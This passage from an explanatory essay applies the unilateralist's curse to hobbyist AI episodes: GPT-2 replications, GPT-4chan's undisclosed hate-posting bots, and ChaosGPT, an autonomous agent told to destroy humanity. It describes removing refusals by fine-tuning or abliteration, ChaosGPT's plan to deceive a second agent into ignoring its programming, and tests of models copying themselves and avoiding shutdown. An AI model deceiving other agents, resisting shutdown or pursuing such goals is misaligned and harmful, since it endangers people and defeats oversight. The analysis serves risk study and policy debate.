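# Lone acts in AI: hobbyists who removed safety training or launched autonomous agents

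## The unilateralist's curse and the terms needed to judge a lone act

A lone act is something one person or a very small group does without the consent of the many others it affects. Since 2019, individuals outside the large AI companies have published AI models that others considered too risky to release. Since 2023, some have published models altered to no longer refuse requests and shared tools for altering other models in the same way. Individuals have also launched programs that choose and carry out their own actions on the internet, sometimes with money to spend or public accounts to post from.

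The unilateralist's curse is a theory from philosophy about why lone acts might happen too often even if everyone able to commit them means well. Whether it applies to the AI episodes depends on the facts of each one, and understanding those facts requires a few technical terms.

### Models, refusals and agents

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files that are easy to copy. A company can keep the files on its own servers and let customers send in requests, which it can log, filter or block, or it can post the files on the internet. An open-weight model is one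 whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source" because most developers who release a model's weights keep back the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. People with little money can adapt such models to minority languages or medical note-taking, run them without sending private data to a company, and examine them for flaws. But the developers have no good way to monitor what people do with the models, and they cannot recall a release or make anyone install a corrected version. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global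 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best models that companies keep to themselves.

A language model fresh from its initial training will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This changes the same parameters as the rest of training, so anyone who has the parameters can change them again. One way is to train the model further on new data, which produces a fine-tune. Most fine-tunes have innocent purposes such as legal drafting, but some no longer refuse harmful requests, by accident or design. Another way is abliteration, which weakens refusal by editing the parameters without retraining the model. An uncensored model is one that someone has altered, by any method, so that it seldom refuses.

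For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers collected 17,727 candidate repositories (folders of published files) from Hugging Face and used a language model, GPT-5, to sort them. It classed 12,360 as connected with the removal of safety guardrails, but only 3,471 of these were original uncensored models. The others included compressed copies, blends of several models, and datasets. These figures are a poor guide to the number of people involved, because one person can publish hundreds of repositories and the search included everything from 15 producers already known to be prolific.

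Compliance rate and uplift both help in judging what an uncensored model can do, but they are easy to confuse. The compliance rate is the share of unsafe test requests that a model answers. Uplift is the help a model gives towards a harmful act beyond what a person could get without it. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only an internet connection. A model may answer every request in a test and still provide no uplift, because its answers are wrong or could be found with a search engine.

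An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Typically, ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model writes the next step, the software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The operator is the person who sets up an agent and can stop it. Someone who publishes a model gives up control of it on publication, whereas an operator can normally still choose to shut the agent down.

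### How the curse works

A person can publish a fine-tune or start an agent without anyone else's agreement. Companies that train open-weight models are in much the same position. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the decision to release rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standards. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what tends to happen when many people each hold a power like this. In one of its invented cases, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. A real case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other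 people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical model behind these stories, N people can each carry out some act, and each wants to do it only if its value to everyone, V, is greater than zero. None of them knows V, so each estimates it. Each estimate equals V plus an independent random error, and each person acts if their estimate is positive.

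Now let the act be harmful, so that V is below zero, and let p be the probability that one person's error is large enough to make the act look good. A single person refrains with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N people refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The harmful act therefore happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.05, each person judges this act correctly 19 times out of 20. The chance of harm is 5% if only one person can act, 23% with five people, 64% with twenty and 99% with a hundred. A larger number of people can outweigh even much better judgement. If each person is wrong only once in 10,000 times (p = 0.0001) but 100,000 people can act, ten of them will approve on average, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved that the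 probability approaches certainty as N grows, except when an act is so bad that no error anyone could make would be big enough to hide it.

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an act to happen more often than is best when any one of many well-meaning people can take it alone, because the most optimistic judge decides. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner can overpay even if bidders estimate an item's worth correctly on average, because the highest guess wins. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and errors fall equally on both sides of the truth. As the group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate drifts further from the truth, and one high estimate is enough for the act to happen.

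The reverse mistake does little damage. If an act is worth doing and one person is too timid to do it, somebody else probably will. (Where each member of a group holds a veto, the pattern flips, and good acts fail too often because the gloomiest judge decides.)

Independence is the weakest assumption when the formula is applied to real communities. People who read the same forums and share the same outlook tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand of them may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent judges, in which case the formula with N = 1,000 would overstate the danger.

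An example shows how much more careful people would have to be. Suppose the true value of the act is −1 and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error is about as large as the harm. One person alone will then approve the act by mistake about 16% of the time. The table shows how the results change as the number of people grows.

| People able to act | Highest estimate, on average | Chance of the act if each acts on any positive estimate | Estimate each must wait for to keep the chance at 5% |
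|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 16% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 58% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 97% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | above 99.99% | 2.3 |

If twenty people each act on any positive estimate, at least one of them acts about 97% of the time. To lower that to 5%, each must act only on an estimate above about 1.8, which means judging the act nearly twice as beneficial as it is actually harmful. Even with this threshold, the group would rarely miss a clearly good act. If the true value were +1 instead of −1, at least one of the twenty would still pass the threshold about 99% of the time.

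But everyone has to take part. If only one of the twenty adopts the higher threshold, the chance of the harmful act falls only from 96.8% to 96.3%. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing anyway, is therefore a natural defence for anyone accused of a lone act.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is the principle of conformity, the proposal that someone able to act alone should give weight to the judgement of others who could act but have not. In its exact form, people who act out of concern for the common good should each become less likely to act alone, by enough that the surplus of harmful acts should disappear if everyone did the same. There are several ways to do this, and the best one depends on whether these people can find and talk to one another.

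People who could each act alone should pool what they know if they can. Twenty people who share their evidence can act on one joint estimate, which will be far more accurate than the highest of twenty separate ones. But they may not know of each other, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with the HIV discovery. Even a full discussion may not settle the matter. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions, but real people start from different assumptions and often still disagree.

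A person who cannot consult the others can still reason about them. One's own decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts. In that case everyone else has considered the act and thought it harmful, and one's own favourable estimate is the highest of the lot. So the sensible question is what the act is probably worth given that fact, and the person should go ahead only if the answer is still positive. Careful bidders at auctions make the same correction when they bid below their own estimate of an item's value. Bostrom and colleagues worked out the best threshold for a group who do not know whether an act is good or bad and think each equally likely. It is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, where a person alone could use zero. (The thresholds in the table answer a different question, since they hold the risk from one particular harmful act down to 5%.)

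Fully rational people would make this correction unprompted, so *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse applies in full only to those who act naively on their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the calculation. It requires at least a rough idea of how many others are in the same position, which a hobbyist seldom has.

The remaining option is to defer in conduct while keeping one's own opinion, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that produces a single decision for the whole group will work. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the chance of the harmful act in the table drops to 16%, however many people there are. No one would accept this rule, and it relies entirely on one person's judgement, but it shows that the problem comes from the number of people deciding separately.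 A majority vote does better still, since a majority of five people wrongly approves the act about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one of them goes ahead when each acts alone.

In practice, the simplest course is to follow laws and customs that already discourage acting alone. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have been enough. Where no such institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, so that they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines. National laws help less when an act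 has effects across borders, because the most permissive country can then let it go ahead, just as the most optimistic person in a group can.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that society already handles much of the problem this way. A chemist who sends a promising drug molecule on to testing despite a possible side effect does little harm, because the later stages are meant to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody has built those later stages, and placed future AI in all three categories.

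People who cannot organise a vote can imagine one, and act only if they believe that most of those able to act would approve. This helps even when the guesses are rough, provided that the optimists realise they are optimists. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. They point out that some people are unable to act only because they judged the act to be wrong and so never acquired the skill. Excluding them would tilt the electorate towards enthusiasts. One could also argue for including everyone the act will affect, which might mean nearly everyone if the act is releasing an AI model that anyone can download.

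It also concedes that mavericks and whistleblowers who defied their peers have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this point as an objection to the whole idea.

### Five questions for each case

The curse arises only under certain conditions, so a harmful lone act is not necessarily an example of it. Five questions distinguish cases of the curse from acts that only look similar.

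1. Did the actor aim at the common good? The model assumes so. People who act for money, attention or spite can do just as much damage, but the explanation is then their motive and not an honest error, and a principle for people who care about the common good gives them no reason to stop.

2. Could many others have acted? If only one person could, a harmful act is an ordinary mistake. The number is hard to establish, since those who think about an act and decide against it usually leave no trace. It can also change quickly. Removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), and has lately become far easier.

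3. Was one act enough? In the model a single decision brings about the whole effect. Publishing a model comes close to this, because others can copy the files without further help from the person who posted them. An agent that achieves nothing until it attracts followers, or until some company agrees to host it, is a poorer fit.

4. Could anyone undo it? Nobody can recall published weights. An operator can usually shut an agent down, though not take back what it has already sent, posted or spent. The curse still operates on reversible acts, in a milder form: putting things right uses up effort, and some of the harm may come before anyone notices.

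5. Did the actor know of objections? Someone who has heard none may have no idea that his or her own estimate lies at the optimistic end. Someone who has heard several, from people equally able to act, holds exactly the evidence to which the principle of conformity gives weight. To go ahead anyway, that person needs a reason for thinking the others mistaken, such as information they lack, and confidence in his or her own first estimate does not supply one.

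## GPT-2 copies and GPT-4chan, 2019 to 2022

The language models used in the first well-known lone acts had no safety training to remove. When the American company OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, its only safeguard was to withhold the full model's files. The company cited concerns about malicious use in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and published a much smaller model instead.

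*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the "staged release" that followed. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, its staff studied whether people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse on social media. The plan could work only if everyone else able to build such a model also held back, and OpenAI had no authority over them.

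### Connor Leahy's decision

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had copied the full GPT-2 model. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. The project had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied most of the computing power free through a programme for researchers. Leahy put its value at about $43,000 when he spoke to Shevlane for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study based on interviews with AI researchers.

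A longer essay of some 11,000 words, published the same day, gave Leahy's case for release and asked readers to prove him wrong. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that borrows the title of one of Leahy's own essays, summarises one of his arguments, that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online. In his interview with Shevlane, Leahy said he was also motivated by distrust of authority and an assumption that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He added that the company's secrecy had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made it "much cooler" to copy.

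Leahy thought most of the people who replied wanted him to go ahead. He had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark explained in more detail how propagandists might use the model, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about misuse but still inclined to publish.

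Leahy changed his mind because of Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that the release mattered because of the custom it would set. He said that some later system would be truly dangerous, and that its makers would need to be able to delay its release without losing out. OpenAI's staged release was an early attempt at such a custom. Leahy agreed at once, and told Shevlane that he had not wanted to become the "famous case" of the first person to break it.

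On 13 June, a week after his announcement, Leahy published his decision to keep the model private. He still stood by most of his first essay, but he now argued that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns, even those that later prove mistaken, because otherwise competition will push everyone to release too soon. This is close to the principle of conformity, since he deferred to others in what he did while largely keeping his own opinion of GPT-2.

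His copy also performed poorly. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reported that he had made beginner's mistakes in testing it. It scored 43.79 on one standard collection of text, compared with 18.67 for OpenAI's model, where a lower score means better prediction. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, though someone might have used the copy as a shortcut to a stronger model. Leahy later wrote that this failure at first encouraged him to release the files, because most of the danger was gone, and that he held back mainly as a sign of good faith.

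One commenter on *The Hacker Learns to Trust* suspected that Leahy was motivated by vanity, since a principled essay about restraint was the most flattering way out of an embarrassing failure. The post's author replied that a new argument had changed Leahy's mind, after an hour with friendly people from a prestigious company had not. The reply is persuasive about why he changed his mind, but it doesn't show what he would have done with a copy that worked.

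### The copy that Gokaslan and Cohen released

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size version. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published one. Their copy predicted text slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model but better than its second largest, according to Shevlane.

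Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 made sense only if the model was hard to copy. Two students with no experience in language modelling had just copied it, which meant that many others could too, including people with bad intentions. The paper also argued that publishing the copy would help defenders. It cited research on Grover, a similar model built to write fake news, which found that such models are the best tools for detecting the text they produce.

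The first part of this argument, that someone else would have done the same, ignores the difference between building a model and downloading one. Gokaslan and colleagues valued the computing power for one training run at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project, with ten attempts, had used about $500,000 worth, all provided free by Google, though a patient person might manage it for under $10,000. Once the files were online, anyone could download the model without the money, the skill or Google's help.

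The point about defenders is stronger, but helping them did not require a public release. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, sent the largest version to researchers who asked for it by email. He vetted them lightly, by looking up each person's name on Google.

The two students had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no reply. They did not consult OpenAI's policy team about their plan to publish. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the Google staff who provided the computing power advised them to release the model quietly, because Leahy had attracted too much attention and Google did not want headlines about handing out "dangerous compute". The company had a commercial reason to help, because each copy of GPT-2 advertised Google's chips over those of its rival NVIDIA.

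A full-size model therefore reached the internet even though Leahy had held his back, as had several firms that Shevlane lists, including Hugging Face, the Israeli company AI21 and NVIDIA. But the two students probably made one available only a few weeks earlier than it would otherwise have been. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, also without consulting OpenAI's policy team, and the Grover team released its largest version. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it was completing its original plan, though one of its staff admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

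None of this appears to have done much damage. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, but almost no one acting on it. They could not rule out secret use by governments or skilled criminals. Willison (2024) wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. Clark, looking back that year, drew a comparison with financial trading, where people can correctly predict what will happen but misjudge when.

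The students' most lasting contribution was the collection of web pages they assembled to train their copy. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023, and researchers had used it to build other leading models. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that came to favour publication. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* calls it futile to try to keep the technology from bad actors, since many well-funded organisations were acquiring it anyway.

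### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan, which he called the most horrible model on the internet. He took an existing open-weight model, GPT-J, and trained it further on about three and a half years of posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board. The posts came from its "politically incorrect" section, /pol/, which is known for racist, antisemitic and misogynist content. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) puts the number of posts at 134.5 million. The training taught GPT-J to imitate hateful writing, but it did not remove any refusals because GPT-J had none.

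Kilcher then used bots running the model to post on /pol/ without telling anyone there. They wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, according to an article critical of the project in The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine. Many users were confused at first, but the rate of posting across the whole board soon convinced them that they were dealing with a bot.

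On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment and published the model on Hugging Face with code for running it, but withheld the code for the bots. In the documentation he strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits and a good understanding of its behaviour, although he had just let it post freely on a public forum.

Hugging Face at first left the model up. In a comment on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, chief executive Clément Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought the field could learn from testing such a model. His conditions were clear warnings and no tool for trying the model on the site. As criticism grew, the company restricted access and then blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted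 the company before publishing, but its system for restricting access was not ready. An employee later said the company probably should have asked him to wait, The Gradient reports.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, wrote that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete instance of harm, or even a likely harm that older models could not have caused. He told a reporter that the project was a "prank" and that users of /pol/ expect bots and foul language. In his view, the worst they had suffered was wondering why somebody apparently in the Seychelles was posting in every thread. He added that 4chan had blocked him and that most sites would stop anyone who tried the same method.

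Kilcher's critics did not document a case of harm. They argued that hateful messages do damage gradually, as air pollution does, so nobody could expect to trace an injury to one source within days. The Gradient added that a model already trained to produce abuse saves work for anyone who wants to build an abusive bot. GPT-J and the collection of posts were both public, so others could have made the same model, but the project had taken Kilcher roughly three months, and downloading the result took far less effort. His claim that the model was more truthful than better-known ones is weak, because all of them did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice test he used to support it.

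On 21 June, after Kilcher had made this defence, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a public letter condemning the deployment. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, and Miles Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's report on GPT-2. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it. They objected chiefly to the bots, which had posted thousands of hateful messages while passing as people, and wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure". Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the letter as "pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher.

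### Persuasion before the act and condemnation after it

Leahy's critics could reach him in time because he had announced his plan more than three weeks ahead and asked for objections. Some commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust* thought he should have written to OpenAI privately first, because a public deadline looks like an ultimatum. But Shlegeris confirmed he would not have contacted Leahy without the public announcement. If Leahy had contacted only OpenAI, he would have had only the arguments that failed to convince him.

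The tone of the replies may also have mattered. One commenter guessed that Leahy would have released the model out of spite if strangers had insulted him while making the same points. Another noted that Leahy had answered plenty of rude messages seriously. Leahy was unusually open to persuasion, so his example is weak evidence that a phone call would stop other people. Kilcher seems to have been less open to it. The Gradient reports that messages on his Discord server, a public chat group, show that he had to some extent expected a hostile reaction from AI ethics researchers, and that they contain no discussion of possible harms.

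The letter against Kilcher came 18 days after his video, when the bots had finished posting and copies of the model were already circulating, so it could only influence later projects. One of these, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, is a newer version of the same idea, available only to researchers whose credentials frzr-labs can verify. Another, the *GPT4chan Series Release*, contains two models trained on other parts of 4chan and leaves out /pol/. Both choices suggest more caution than Kilcher showed, but the hosting site's rules could explain them as well as the letter could.

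## ChaosGPT, April 2023

In April 2023 an anonymous YouTube user started a program that could search the web, save files and run code, and told it to destroy humanity. The user supplied the goal, but nearly everything else came from a free program that anyone could download, released six days earlier. Kilcher, by comparison, had spent about three months on GPT-4chan, and his bots could do little except post on one message board.

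### What Auto-GPT added to a chatbot

The free program was Auto-GPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards published on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a character and up to five goals. Auto-GPT then ran the usual agent loop, in which an OpenAI model chose each step and generated a reason for it, instead of waiting for a new message after each answer as a chatbot does.

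A language model retains nothing between requests, so Auto-GPT stored notes outside the model and fed them back in. The project's own page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, also lists web searches, file storage and extra copies of the model that could take on parts of a job. Richards had business in mind, and an early description quoted in the LessWrong post *Auto GPT open sourced disaster* describes the program as running companies "to increase net worth".

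Auto-GPT normally required the user to approve each step. A setting called continuous mode removed this requirement, making the program fully autonomous. The documentation advised against using this mode, which it called "potentially dangerous", and warned that the program might run forever or do things its user would not usually authorise. The LessWrong poster quoted the warning and added, sarcastically, "Super safe and super good." A separate disclaimer made users solely responsible for what they did with the software and told them to obey the law. Anyone else an unattended agent might affect had to rely on users following this advice.

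### The run of 5 April

On 5 April, the user posted a video of about 25 minutes titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) describes the video opening with continuous mode switched on and the warning on the screen, so the user at least had the chance to read it. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the program was a modified Auto-GPT using GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, through OpenAI's ordinary paid service.

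The user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever.

Auto-GPT printed the model's output under headings such as "thoughts", "reasoning" and "plan", which made it read like a villain's private thoughts. The model was writing in the character it had been given, and the headings are no evidence that it wanted anything. Its first plan, which Futurism reproduced, was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work them into its long-term planning. The search found a news article on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model then wrote that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, and that it should gain that power by manipulating people through legal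 means, starting on Twitter.

Next, ChaosGPT started a second agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT produced a plan to deceive it and instructed it to ignore its programming, but this didn't work, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

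When Vice published its article, the run had produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said they had to be eliminated. The other asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba.

Publicity helped the account more than the agent's planning had. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet fads, counted over 119,000 views of the video within a week and more than 400 likes for the more popular tweet. On 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities. Know Your Meme's chronology ends there and lists no recruits. One user in *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, doubted that the program was running, since it probably lost its memory whenever somebody switched off the laptop. The user was guessing, but because the operator was anonymous, outsiders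 could not tell whether the agent or a person was writing the later tweets.

### Why it achieved nothing

Poor planning would have been enough to stop ChaosGPT. Auto-GPT had trouble even with harmless goals. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger TheZvi looked for things Auto-GPT had accomplished in its first weeks and found almost nothing beyond some market research. It lost focus, got caught in loops and left work half finished. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, tried Auto-GPT on simple jobs, such as writing a series of blog posts from a list, and was surprised by how often it wandered off task. The commenter concluded that in an ordinary chat the human does much of the work by constantly correcting the model; in continuous mode, Auto-GPT ran without a human to do this.

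ChaosGPT might have failed even with a better model. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, connect early versions to a simple loop that could run code and delegate to copies of itself. These versions were ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The tests were preliminary. They did not cover the final model, and the testers could not fine-tune the model for the task. But the tasks were far easier than conquering the world, and the model was stronger than the one ChaosGPT reportedly used.

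ChaosGPT also lacked the means to carry out its goals. It could read public web pages, write files, run code and tweet. Finding out which bomb was the largest did not bring it closer to having one, and the user on OpenAI's forum pointed out that passwords protect most critical systems and that the agent had no special skill at breaking in. It also depended on OpenAI, because every step required a request to the company's servers. One LessWrong commenter noted that OpenAI could stop such an agent by cutting off its access, but that no single company would have a "stop button" for an agent running on an open-weight model.

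Safety training played a smaller part. It probably explains the second agent's refusal, the only point in the video where a model turned down the project. But the first agent, which ran on the same model according to The Decoder, accepted the goal of destroying humanity and kept planning. Safety training at that time taught a model to refuse particular requests, and most of the requests here were innocuous individually, such as searching for a famous bomb, saving some notes or writing a tweet. The refusal also hindered ChaosGPT very little, because a cooperative helper would only have brought back more search results.

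Academic accounts have overstated how far ChaosGPT got around the model's safeguards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters". *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey that cites it, says that ChaosGPT itself circumvented "AI's safety barriers". The user did get past a safeguard in the sense that the first agent accepted a goal it should arguably have refused. But the user could not have removed the model's safety training without access to its parameters, and the one visible attempt to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions failed.

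### A joke, a stunt or a warning

Someone posted the video in Auto-GPT's Discord community with the comment "This is not funny." Vice's reporter quoted the comment and disagreed, at least for the time being, because the damage amounted to two tweets. Futurism mocked the agent throughout its article ("Better luck next time, kid") but still called the experiment worrying, mostly because of the human motives behind it.

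The user's motives are unknown. The video's title and the theatrical character suggest a stunt for an audience, and a person who seriously wanted to hurt people would have had little reason to film the attempt and post it on YouTube. Unlike Leahy, the user did not ask for objections beforehand, and the Discord comment came after the run.

Some readers on LessWrong wanted a much harsher response. One wanted the user prosecuted and thought people should treat such a project as close to attempted terrorism, even when the agent is weak, so that telling an AI to hurt everyone never becomes a running joke. Another replied that the law already covers such a project to the extent that it is dangerous, just as it covers rolling a boulder down a hill towards people. By that standard, ChaosGPT was probably not a crime, because it could not have hurt anyone. A third expected no new law until something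 bad had happened, because late-night comedians would ridicule any politician who proposed one.

Others thought the user had done the public a favour. They argued that if people were going to give agents destructive goals sooner or later, it was better to find out while the models were too weak to succeed. TheZvi made a similar argument about Auto-GPT as a whole, saying that people would certainly turn language models into agents, so they should start with weak ones and meet the problems gradually instead of suddenly running a far more powerful model in such a loop. This is a reasonable case for experimenting early, but it works only if somebody learns from the experiments, and it doesn't require anyone to run them unsupervised on the open internet. One commenter welcomed the publicity but worried that nobody can tell in advance when a dumb bot will hit on a clever idea by accident.

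### How safety writers used the episode

People who worry about catastrophic AI had often been asked why a machine would want to destroy humanity. TheZvi thought ChaosGPT supplied at least part of the answer, which was that humans would tell it to. One LessWrong commenter had been imagining elaborate disasters in which an AI secretly develops the wrong aims, but realised that "some idiot" would give a much stronger model the same instruction. Someone replied that researchers had long known about this possibility.

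The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, discussed the case within weeks in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*. It conceded that the agent lacked the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, and could at worst tweet about them. But it called the episode an example of the unilateralist's curse, arguing that once an AI can cause severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm".

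Only part of the theory applies here. One person is indeed enough, but Bostrom and colleagues were explaining how well-meaning people do harm through honest misjudgement, and overestimating the benefits does not explain why someone would ask a machine to destroy humanity. If the user was joking, the relevant judgement is whether the joke was safe. The newsletter itself discussed ChaosGPT under the danger from "individual bad actors".

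That June, Hendrycks, who directs the Center, worked with Mazeika and Woodside to distinguish more carefully between well-meaning people who act unilaterally and people who might unleash harmful agents on purpose. Their example of the first is a research team that releases a biological AI model in the hope of saving lives when most others would think it too dangerous. They discuss ChaosGPT with the second group, whose motive could be malice or a belief that AI ought to replace humanity. They call ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

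Yoshua Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* cites ChaosGPT in answering the question of why anyone in their right mind would ask a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio replies that history is full of terrible acts, and that a few people with violent or misguided intentions are enough if the technology is dangerous. He writes that ChaosGPT had shown "as a joke for now" that a person could give the instruction, and asks what such an instruction might do in five or ten years. In a later statement to a US Senate forum, he described a person deliberately giving a powerful AI a dangerous goal as the simplest way to lose control of one.

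### Willingness and danger

Bengio's FAQ also contains a rough formula, which helps to show how much a case like this can prove. It combines four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will intentionally give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues harmful aims nobody intended.
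- D: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, and ChaosGPT is evidence about B. If all four probabilities were 50%, to take an illustrative figure, the risk would be about 19%. If ChaosGPT then convinced someone that B was certain, their estimate would rise to 25%, but it would still depend mostly on how capable AI becomes and how good the defences are. Proof of willingness would matter even less to someone who already thought C likely, since an agent with a badly worded harmless goal could do the same damage.

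ChaosGPT is only partial evidence for B. It shows that within a week of the tool's release, someone gave a destructive goal to an agent that almost everyone expected to fail. A person who does that as a joke may well refuse to do it with an agent that might succeed. But agents improve gradually, and a prankster may not notice when the joke becomes dangerous. One known case among many users also suggests that few people do such things, though in a large enough group a few will be enough.

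The failure is equally weak evidence about later agents. It was a single run on a model that was already second-best in April 2023. Agents have since become far more capable, and developers routinely let them run code and use browsers, files and outside services directly, as the 2026 report *Agents of Chaos* describes. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists, among other incidents, one in which an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code.

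## Uncensored fine-tunes and their makers' reasons, 2023

ChaosGPT depended on OpenAI's servers, but hobbyists who wanted a model beyond any company's control already had one, because someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA a month earlier.

### The LLaMA leak

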